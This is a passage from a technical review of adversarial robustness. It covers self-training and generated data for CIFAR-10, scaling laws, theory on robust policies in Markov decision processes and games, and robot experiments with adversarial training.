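Robust self-training adds new images, but it also trains the robust network to match the labels an ordinary network assigns. Zhou and Pei found that such guidance can raise standard accuracy without new images, so the improvement might come from the labels instead of the added images.

Carmon and colleagues' experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, helps separate the two. SVHN has a core training set of 73,000 images and 531,000 easier extra images, all with true labels. At a budget of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 94.7% standard and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with labels from an ordinary network raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, while adding them with their true labels gave 97.5% and 86.4%. True labels worked slightly better than the network's, so the images themselves account for nearly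 all of the gain on SVHN.

The extra images do need labels of some kind. Raghunathan and colleagues also report a method that only requires the network's answer on each unlabelled image to stay the same under attack, and its standard accuracy was 83.2%, below that of TRADES without any extra images. But the labels can come from a fairly weak source. Carmon and colleagues used only 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones, and matched the robust accuracy of training on all 50,000 labelled images.

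Altered copies of existing images didn't have the same effect. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of distortions. Both are known to help ordinary training considerably, but they essentially didn't improve robust training on the original 50,000 images.

Adding more images also brings diminishing returns. The first 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the robustness gain of all 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues caution that they couldn't tune the settings properly for each amount. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 images still added 1.83 points of robust accuracy. It also explains that the collection limits how far this can go, because the more images are taken from it, the smaller the share that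 show anything in the ten classes. Many of the images labelled "frog" or "deer" in Carmon and colleagues' set already showed something else.

### Hundreds of millions of generated images

Image generators removed this limit on quantity. Most of those used in this work are diffusion models, which learn from the CIFAR-10 training images to turn random noise into similar pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the teams of Rebuffi, Gowal and Wang raised robust accuracy between 2021 and 2023 with up to 50 million generated images. The network Wang's team trained in 2023 has 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy against AutoAttack.

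Bartoldson and colleagues found that this network was too large for the amount of its training data. With the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 93.11% standard and 71.59% robust accuracy. Their largest network has 366 million parameters and leads RobustBench with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. It processed 500 million training images, drawn from 300 million different generated images and some real ones.

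These gains required a great deal of computation. Carmon and colleagues trained their network in 28 hours on four graphics cards. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for training computation, their largest network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly 500 times as many as Carmon and colleagues' network. Its standard accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than the earlier network's 89.7%.

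Generated images don't match real ones exactly. Researchers measure their quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a standard network's representations of generated and real images to compare their statistics. A lower FID means a closer match. Bartoldson and colleagues made training sets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, and better images gave a lower loss for the same compute. With the worst images, using extra compute for a larger network helped more than using it for more images. Yet a network trained on 300 million good generated images and no real ones reached 93.27% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy on the real test set, so the mismatch can't be very harmful at the current level of accuracy.

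The success of generated images also suggests that a shortage of data is not the whole explanation. A generator trained on 50,000 images has no other information about what cats and trucks look like, but it evidently interpolates between those images better than adversarial training does. Raghunathan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for linear regression, where accuracy fell only when there were too few examples and the rule for choosing among the solutions that fit them was poor.

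### A scaling law for robustness

To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images. For N parameters and D training images, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

The terms with N and D shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. B and E depend on image quality. For a perfect generator, with an FID of zero, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For their best actual generator, B is about 7.5 and E about 0.56. A straight line then converts loss into robust accuracy:

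$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The formulas give 73.7% for the record network if all its training images are treated as output from the best generator. This is almost exactly the measured value. The table shows their results for other cases.

| Case | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Record network as trained | 73.7% |
| Ten times as many parameters | 75.5% |
| Ten times as many images | 76.0% |
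| Same number of images from a perfect generator | 78.0% |
| Unlimited size and data, best current generator | 83.7% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect generator | 89.8% |

Improving the images would therefore help more than using ten times as many of today's quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with perfect images, human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times as many as their record network used. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain. Another formula that fits their data about as well gives an E of 0.52, which would put the limit near 87%.

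The scaling law doesn't show whether the gap in standard accuracy would close. The loss L combines performance on clean and attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues convert it only into robust accuracy. Standard accuracy can't be lower than robust accuracy, so a 90% limit on robust accuracy implies only that standard accuracy would be at least 90% at that limit, and today's networks already exceed that. The study also covers only CIFAR-10 and WideResNets.

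### Attacked images that people misread

The predicted limit of 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to ask whether the remaining images can be classified at all. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. The people then labelled the original versions. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

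The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid because they no longer showed their original class. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

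The panel consisted of only three colleagues, and the match with the scaling law may partly be luck. Even so, this is better evidence than Tramèr and colleagues had that perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 budget can change an image's correct label. Attacks on highly robust networks seem especially likely to change the label, because fooling such a network requires changing what the image appears to show.

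Attacks that change what an image shows could also affect standard accuracy if they occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which a ten-step training attack turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still require the answer "horse", which could distort the boundary between the two classes for ordinary pictures as well. They call this result preliminary and didn't measure how many training images it affects.

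It would fit with the finding in *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) that using weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary raises standard accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. The paper's full method uses no new images either. It takes two altered copies of a training image, attacks both and blends the results. The network is then trained to make its output for the blend match the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies.

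Wang and colleagues motivate this with a theorem showing that unlabelled examples close the gap between standard and robust error in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. The theorem assumes fresh examples, but the method uses altered copies of old ones. Since altered copies alone helped so little in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, any benefit more likely comes from the new training objective than from an increase in effective data.

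### What the remaining gap implies

The self-training experiments are the strongest direct evidence for dataset insufficiency. On CIFAR-10, adding new images raised both standard and robust accuracy and closed about 40% of the gap, with the same attack budget and type of training. This result is inconsistent with any explanation in which the whole loss is permanent.

The 60% that remained could still be due to insufficient data, since half a million images may be too few, so it doesn't establish a permanent loss. The experiments do limit how large such a loss could be. One network reached 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy, and no classifier can exceed 100%, so at that level of robustness the data distribution can force a loss of at most about 6.3 points of standard accuracy, apart from sampling error in the test set. It could force a larger loss at higher levels of robustness.

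Non-robust features could explain either the part of the accuracy gap that extra data closes or the part that remains. Extra data would help a robust network compensate for losing these features, but only on images that robust features are enough to classify. If some images can be recognised only by non-robust features, the gap would level off above zero as data is added.

The effect of network size is harder to separate from that of data, because the record results increased both. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, small networks underfitted the largest training sets, and the best use of extra compute was to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. With a small network, extra data could therefore seem to stop helping sooner than it would with a larger one. The training objective also matters. With the same 500,000 extra images, standard adversarial training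 had 2.1 points higher standard accuracy than TRADES but 4.6 points lower robust accuracy.

A more decisive experiment would train ordinary and robust networks of several sizes on the same growing collection of images, and fit a curve for each size to the difference in standard accuracy between the two. A curve that levelled off above zero at every size would suggest a permanent loss of accuracy. Real photographs would be preferable to generated images, because the generator could distort the gap. For example, a diffusion model might reproduce fragile patterns less faithfully than visible shapes, which would lower the ordinary network's accuracy and make the gap look smaller than it is.

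## Proofs about policies: must a robust agent give up reward?

An image classifier's answer for one picture has no effect on the next picture. But a robot or a game-playing program acts many times, and each action helps determine what it faces next. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Depending on what the attacker can change, a policy that is robust to attack may also have to give up some reward when there is no attack.

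### Decision processes and three kinds of attacker

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026) sets out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's return is its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100.

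Researchers study three kinds of attacker:

- One alters observations. The robot stands where it stands, but its camera image is wrong.
- One alters the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action. The floor is more slippery than usual, or something pushes the robot.
- One is an opponent in a game, who makes legal moves and wants the agent to lose.

The natural return N(π) of a policy π is its expected return without an attacker, and its robust return R(π) is its expected return under the worst allowed attack. A game always has an opponent, so natural return there means the expected return against the opponents an agent usually meets.

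If the attacker is allowed to do nothing, robust return can't exceed natural return. Let π₀ be the policy with the highest natural return and π* the one with the highest robust return, for a given starting point. Then

$$N(\pi_0) \ge N(\pi^*) \ge R(\pi^*) \ge R(\pi_0)$$

A robust agent gives up N(π₀) − N(π*) in natural return. By this chain, that loss is at most N(π₀) − R(π*), the gap between the best return without an attacker and the best return under attack. So if an attacker can only slightly reduce the best achievable return, the robust agent gives up little natural return.

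### Attacks on what the agent sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state, an attacker may show the agent any state from a permitted set. The agent chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

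Their example has three states arranged in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. Moving from state 1 earns a reward of 1, and so does staying in state 2 or state 3. The other choices earn nothing. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The table gives the return from each starting state with γ = 0.99. The policy in the last row is an addition to their example.

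| Policy | No attacker (from 1, 2, 3) | Worst attack (from 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum: leave 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100, 99, 0 | 100, 99, 0 |

The ordinary optimal policy fails completely because the attacker can make it choose the wrong action every time. The other policies ignore their observations, so the attacker cannot change their actions.

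Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that, among policies without memory, the best defence may have to be random, since no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin from every start. They also conclude that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every start, although an ordinary decision process always has one. To secure 100 from state 2, the agent must stay no matter what it is shown, and then it earns nothing from state 1.

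Earlier work left open whether memory would allow a policy to be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that it doesn't, even if the policy can use everything it has seen. They also prove that a policy with the highest robust return does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed.

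In the ring, the trade-off depends on where the agent starts. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move once and then stay, which earns the full 100 under any attack, so it gives up no reward to be robust. If all three starts are equally likely and the agent doesn't see its rewards, the most it can guarantee under attack is 66.7, by always staying. An attacker can hold any policy that would otherwise earn the full 100 to 33 or less. This trade-off comes from the task itself, so neither more data nor a larger network would remove it.

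However, the attacker in the ring is very strong, because it can replace a state with one that requires a different action, much as an image attacker with an unlimited budget can replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon.

For weaker attackers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues bound the damage to a given policy. The drop from natural to robust return is at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) r_{\max}\, D$$

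where r_max is the largest possible reward and D is the most that an attack can change the policy's action probabilities in any state. This suggests penalising a policy for changing its behaviour under attack, much as TRADES does for classifiers. But the coin-tosser has a D of zero and still earns only half the possible reward, so a small drop under attack doesn't imply a good policy. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it says something only when D is below about 0.5%.

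Kaplowitz and colleagues computed the loss exactly for a short stretch of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. With the default settings, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal, so the agent didn't need to look at the screen and attacks on it were harmless. They therefore started the game in one of two random positions that the attacker could make look alike. When both sides had memory, the agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker and 0.817 with one. By the chain of inequalities above, the robust policy gives up at most 0.040 of its natural return, or about 5%. When neither side had memory, the value under attack was 0.759.

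Memory doesn't always help the agent. Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-step game in which the agent's guaranteed value was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did, because an attacker with memory could adapt its lies to the agent's first move.

Finding a good defence is hard even when one exists. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that computing the best memoryless defence against observation attacks is NP-hard. Kaplowitz and colleagues allow memory, but their solver took 20 to 30 times as long for every two steps they added to the game. A trained agent may therefore lose natural return only because training stopped at a poor policy.

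### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can never show the agent a state whose best action differs from that of the true state. Under this consistency condition, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, so the agent gives up no reward by being robust.

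In the proof, the ordinary optimal policy picks the best action for whatever state the attacker shows, which is also the best action for the true state. The attack therefore doesn't change its behaviour, so its robust return equals its natural return, and no policy can have a higher robust return.

Suppose the attacker can shift the observed state by up to ε, and two states are linked by a path along which the state changes gradually. The condition requires points on the path less than ε apart to have the same best action, so the two ends must have the same best action too. If such paths link all the states, a single action is best everywhere and the agent does not need to observe the state. In a task where the best action varies, the condition can therefore hold only if states with different best actions are more than ε apart. This is the counterpart of separated data for classifiers.

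Li and colleagues reply that the exceptions are rare. They prove that the condition fails only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or where the best action changes because an action's value jumps. They estimate this region's size at about ε^d for a state with d dimensions, which would be negligible. This estimate is right if the ties are isolated points, but a boundary between regions with different best actions is normally a surface, and the layer within ε of a surface has a volume proportional to ε. In an example from their paper, the vulnerable region has a size of about 2ε.

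An agent can also visit a small region constantly. A controller that balances a pole must push one way when the pole leans left and the other way when it leans right. The best push switches direction at the upright position, which is where a good controller keeps the pole.

A better argument for a small cost is that mistakes near a tie are usually cheap. Suppose the long-run value of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. An observation that is off by ε can then make the ordinary optimum choose an action worth at most 2Lε less than the best one. Over the whole run it loses at most

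$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The optimal robust policy loses at most this much natural return. The bound fails where values change abruptly, as at the edge of a cliff, because a slightly wrong observation there can be disastrous.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, drops the assumption about the task and instead restricts the attacker to showing the agent states that have the same best action as the true state. The theorem then holds for any task, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can show states with a different best action.

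How well the condition fits probably varies by task. In a video game, two screens that call for different moves usually differ by a whole displaced object, so an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can't turn one into the other. But a larger Euclidean budget can be enough. The two Freeway positions that Kaplowitz and colleagues used were within an attacker's reach, and the distance between them, if spread evenly, would be only about 2.7 grey levels per pixel. A robot's joint angles and the best force to apply both vary continuously, so almost any change in the observation changes the best action a little.

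### Why ordinary training still gives fragile agents

Ordinary training often fails to produce robust agents, even if the optimum it aims at is often nearly robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. Many agents learn a function Q that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Training makes the average error of Q small, but Li and colleagues prove that in some tasks, an estimate with an arbitrarily small average error can leave almost every state open to attack.

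For example, let the states be the points between 0 and 1, and let ε be 0.01. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong action only in intervals of width 0.00001, spaced 0.01 apart. These intervals cover 0.1% of the states, so the agent does very well without an attacker. But every state is within ε of one of the intervals, so the attacker can always show the agent a state inside one.

This can't happen in their example if the largest error of Q, and not just the average error, is small enough. The vulnerable states are then mostly those within ε of a true boundary. Li and colleagues therefore train on an approximation to the largest error. On this account, the training objective is at fault, and correcting it should improve robust return without lowering natural return. The slivers resemble the quirks that Nakkiran found in image classifiers, which predict nothing useful and which a network can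 lose without becoming less accurate.

The argument requires a network that can represent Q accurately everywhere and enough data to learn Q. An agent with a small network might avoid extreme errors in rare states only by making larger errors in common ones, which would reduce its natural return.

### Attacks on how the world responds

For an attacker who alters the dynamics, the usual model is the robust Markov decision process. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the robust return as the minimum over a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities:

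$$R(\pi) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} N_P(\pi)$$

Here N_P(π) is the policy's expected return when the transition probabilities are P. The agent sees the true state, which makes the problem easier. If the attacker's options in one state don't depend on its choices in others, and the sets of options meet certain technical conditions, one policy is optimal from every starting state. The policy often doesn't need memory. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) proves that, for average reward per step, memoryless policies do as well as any others whenever a certain equation for the robust value has a solution.

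A process from Grand-Clément's notes shows that a trade-off can still arise. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. Suppose p is normally 0.8, but an attacker can set it anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Always choosing the first action reaches the good state 80% of the time without an attacker and 40% in the worst case. Choosing by coin toss reaches it 50% of the time whatever p is, and no policy has a better guarantee. The robust agent therefore gives up 30 percentage points in normal conditions to gain 10 in the worst case.

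If the attacker could only lower p to 0.6, the first action would still be better at every permitted value, and the ordinary optimum would also be the robust one. As with observations, a robust agent gives up no reward when no allowed attack changes which action is best.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an upper bound on the reward lost to robustness. Some ordinary optimal policy has a worst-case average reward within σH₀ of the best natural average, where σ is the size of the allowed change to the dynamics and H₀ is a constant for the task. The optimal robust policy therefore gives up at most σH₀ of natural reward per step. Ordinary planning may be good enough when the changes are small.

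For larger changes, an ordinary controller can fail badly. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares ordinary and robust planning in three small models. The ordinary controller's worst-case average rewards were −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best possible values were 0, −0.075 and 0.4. These figures measure how much robustness an ordinary planner misses, not how much natural reward a robust planner gives up.

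Robust agents may lose some natural reward unnecessarily. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that several policies can share the highest worst-case return yet earn different amounts under less adverse dynamics. An algorithm that optimizes only for the worst case does not distinguish between them. "Best-effort" policies keep the worst-case guarantee and are chosen from these candidates by their performance under other dynamics. Here too, the unnecessary loss comes from the objective.

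### Opponents in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, which is the most a player can guarantee against any opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, and in these games an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as perfect defence. So a player who adopts an equilibrium strategy gives up no worst-case reward, and no other strategy would earn more against a perfect opponent.

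A robust agent may earn less against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against both opponents.

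| Strategy | Against the rock-lover | Against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

In the middle row, the player keeps two thirds of the profit at a third of the risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports a similar effect for a method that mixes a model of the opponent with worst-case play. Some mixtures made the player much less exploitable and reduced its profit only slightly.

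Rock-paper-scissors forces a trade-off because only the uniform strategy guarantees 0, and that strategy can't profit from any opponent. In other games, an equilibrium strategy can win when the opponent makes outright mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) studies players who exploit an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing the value of the game. Computing that value exactly is practical only in small games. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains a network to adapt to its opponents, uses Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game, because researchers can compute its equilibrium. For full-sized poker, where players have only an approximate equilibrium, Jeary and Turrini replace the game's value with the worst-case payoff of the player's own strategy.

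Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, describe Go as zero-sum and say that it has no fundamental trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Being zero-sum doesn't guarantee this, as rock-paper-scissors shows, but Go also has no hidden information and, under common scoring rules, no draws, so every position is a win for one side under perfect play. A perfect player in a winning position beats every opponent, so it has nothing more to gain from a weak one. In a losing position it can't guarantee a win against anyone, so it is free to play for the mistakes its particular opponent is likely to make. A perfect player therefore gives up nothing by being robust, if only winning counts. Real Go programs aren't perfect, and Tseng and colleagues found that the ones they tried to make robust could still be beaten.

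The other two attackers also fit the zero-sum model. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat disturbances to a simulated robot as the moves of an adversary whose reward is the negative of the robot's. The adversary's maximum force corresponds to the perturbation budget, and they note that too much force makes the task impossible. An equilibrium policy for this game has the best possible robust return. But a robot at work usually faces no adversary, which amounts to playing a very weak opponent. The natural return that an equilibrium policy loses is the extra return that a policy exploiting this opponent would earn. Modeling a problem as a zero-sum game therefore doesn't show that a policy can be robust without losing natural return.

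### Fragile features and missing data

For a classifier, a non-robust feature predicts the label until an attacker reverses it. For a policy, the equivalent is anything that normally indicates the best action but that an attacker can turn against the agent. If the attacker alters observations, it may be a faint pattern on the screen. If the attacker alters the dynamics, it may be the grip of the floor, if a walking robot has learned a fast gait that works only on carpet. In a game, it may be an opponent's habit. A player who relies on the rock-lover's preference for rock gains 0.25 points a round, but loses a full point a round when the opponent switches to scissors.

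A shortage of data takes a different form in reinforcement learning, because a policy's own actions affect which situations it sees. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identifies incomplete exploration as a root cause of poor generalisation. An agent that plays well soon stops visiting the situations that bad play leads to, and those may be the ones an attacker would force it into.

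*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that an agent cannot always learn a robust policy by acting only in the ordinary world. In its example, an agent that starts in a good state always stays there under the ordinary dynamics but can end up in a bad state under the worst-case dynamics. Because the agent never sees the bad state in training, no algorithm can learn the right response to it, and the agent's total shortfall in robust return grows in proportion to the number of episodes. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) extends the result to games with several learners.

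Such an agent needs data from different states. More data of the same kind would not help it, although extra photographs did help robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. A simulator that can start in any state would provide the needed data, and so would a training adversary like that of Pinto and colleagues, which pushes the agent into difficult states. Self-play can leave a similar gap in the training data. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs are vulnerable because they train against copies of themselves, which share their weaknesses and so never exploit them.

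The impossibility proof is about robust return, like the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues for classifiers. An agent that never enters the bad state in ordinary conditions loses no natural return by not knowing about it. Scarce data could still lower natural return, because when the number of training steps is fixed, each step that an adversary forces the agent to spend in bad states leaves one fewer for practising the ordinary task. If that is the cause, longer training should recover the loss, unlike in the ring of three states with a random start, where it would not.

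## Experiments on robots and reinforcement-learning agents

The proofs do not show how much natural return real agents lose when they become robust. Controllers that learn from recorded examples often lose a great deal. Results are more mixed for agents that learn by acting in a simulator, and some of these agents performed better after training against an adversary, even when no adversary was present.

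### A robot that obeys gestures

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person. The person switches it on and off with gestures. While it is on, the robot faces the person and stays about a metre away. A ResNet-50 classifies the gestures from camera images. A smaller network takes a laser (lidar) scan of 541 distances to the surroundings and outputs one of seven movements, such as "forward" or "left backward".

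The researchers trained the gesture network against the one-step attack, with perturbation limits of 1 and 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, well below the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. They then tested the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator wearing a surgical mask, and counted how often a misread gesture wrongly switched it on or off.

| Training budget | Accuracy on attacked training images | Standard accuracy on validation images | Misread gestures on the robot |
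|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

People can't see a change of 2, but training against it made the robot misread nine times as many gestures. The network got only 32.5% of the attacked training images right, about as many as guessing among three answers would give. Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network failed differently, fitting its attacked training images perfectly but doing worse on new ones. Lechner and colleagues had only 1,825 training images, so to avoid overfitting they adjusted just the last few layers of a network already trained on ImageNet. Those layers probably couldn't produce robust answers from the fixed layers' fragile features. If so, the small training set caused the failure indirectly, by leading the researchers to limit what the network could learn.

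For the lidar network, they replaced the perturbation budget with a safety rule that the robot must never drive forward when something is less than 20 cm ahead. They enforced the rule with interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a set of inputs. At level 1, the rule applies when three neighbouring laser beams measure less than 20 cm and the other beams measure anything up to 3 metres. At level 2, one beam measuring less than 20 cm is enough. Level 3 also allows the other beams to measure up to 4 metres.

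| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attacker who alters the scan can make the ordinary network drive the robot forward when a large object is 10 cm in front of it. The other networks are provably immune to this attack, but none of them could get the robot through a narrow hallway.

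At levels 1 and 2, the network fitted the training scans about as well as the ordinary network but did worse on new scans, as dataset insufficiency predicts. There were only 2,705 training scans. At level 3, the network couldn't fit even the training scans. The rule covers every combination of distances in the permitted range, and most of them could never occur in a real room. Much of the network's capacity may therefore be used on scans that the robot will never receive.

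### Why small losses matter more in a control loop

A small loss of accuracy can matter more for a controller than on an image benchmark, where each mistake affects only one image. A controller makes many decisions in a row, and one bad decision can end the run. Suppose a car makes 1,000 steering decisions per run, its errors are independent, and any error causes a crash. Lowering its accuracy from 99.99% to 99.9%, a change that would hardly be noticeable on CIFAR-10, reduces the share of runs it finishes from about 90% to 37%.

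A slightly wrong steering command also moves the car to a part of the lane that the human driver rarely visited while recording the training data, where another error is more likely.

But a control loop can also hide mistakes. The gesture network trained with a budget of 1 made 4.5 times as many validation errors as the ordinary one, yet it misread no more gestures on the robot. One reason is that some errors have no effect, such as reading "enable" when the robot is already on.

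How the errors are distributed therefore matters as well as how many there are. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

- A transient error is a wrong answer at an isolated input, with correct answers all around it.
- A conditional error is confined to one kind of situation.
- A systematic error affects every input, as when a car always steers slightly too far left.

Lechner and colleagues class the gesture network's mistakes as transient and the lidar network's as conditional. The gesture network's mistakes were spread over all the scenarios. At levels 1 and 2, the lidar network failed only while driving forward, the movement that the safety rule restricts. The stricter lidar networks also failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed. Conditional errors can make a robot useless for a particular job even when its average accuracy is acceptable, for example if it fails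 every time it enters the hallway.

They also prove that the network's expected loss is no higher inside the regions the safety rule covers than outside them. The theorem adds little, because it assumes that training pushes the loss inside those regions below some threshold while the loss elsewhere stays above it. It also compares one network's loss on two kinds of input, rather than comparing a robust network with an ordinary one.

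### Do larger networks fix the problem?

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods make adversarial training practical for robots. The study covers 456 networks in its final version, up from 435 in the first. One idea it tests is that robustness requires far more parameters than ordinary fitting does, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness.

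In the first task, driving, the networks learned to predict the curvature of the road from camera images, using recordings of a human driver in summer and winter. Each network then drove 100 simulated runs in each of four conditions: summer and winter, using new recordings, and autumn and night, which were absent from the training data. Leaving the road counted as a crash. There was no attacker during these runs, so the crashes measure only natural performance.

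| Network | Condition | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional (0.44 million parameters) | Summer and winter, 200 runs | 0 | 0 | 14 | 63 |
| Large convolutional (7.7 million) | Summer and winter, 200 runs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 39 |
| Vision transformer (2.0 million) | Summer and winter, 200 runs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Small convolutional | Autumn, 100 runs | 1 | 30 | 61 | 85 |
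| Large convolutional | Autumn, 100 runs | 1 | 14 | 67 | 86 |
| Vision transformer | Autumn, 100 runs | 0 | 43 | 74 | 78 |

In familiar conditions, the larger convolutional network crashed less often than the small one. The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had about a quarter as many parameters as the large convolutional network but did best at the largest budget, so architecture mattered as well as size.

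Two changes that had helped robust image classifiers were less useful here. A smoother activation function raised the small network's crashes from 63 to 159 at budget 8. Stronger weight decay helped only at small budgets.

In autumn, neither network size nor architecture gave consistent protection. Networks drove almost perfectly with ordinary training, but crashed in 14 to 43 of 100 runs when trained against changes of a single brightness step. At night, even the ordinary networks crashed in 36 to 71 of 100 runs, and most of the robust ones did worse. Lechner and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of design and budget, so differences of a few crashes mean little, but the autumn losses are far too large and consistent to be due to chance.

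### Familiar and unfamiliar places

The second task was again gesture recognition, but with every layer trained and each run repeated five times. Lechner and colleagues took 459 new test photographs at a different time and place, because the old validation images came from the same sessions as the training images. The table shows the results for the smallest convolutional network and the largest transformer.

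| Network | Training budget | Validation images | Validation images, attacked with budget 4 | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | 0 | 99.5% | 8.7% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 98.7% | 89.5% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 70.3% | 66.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-Large (304 million parameters) | 0 | 98.7% | 44.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | 2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 89.6% |
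| ViT-Large | 4 | 98.6% | 93.3% | 71.0% |
| ViT-Large | 8 | 64.6% | 63.0% | 47.2% |

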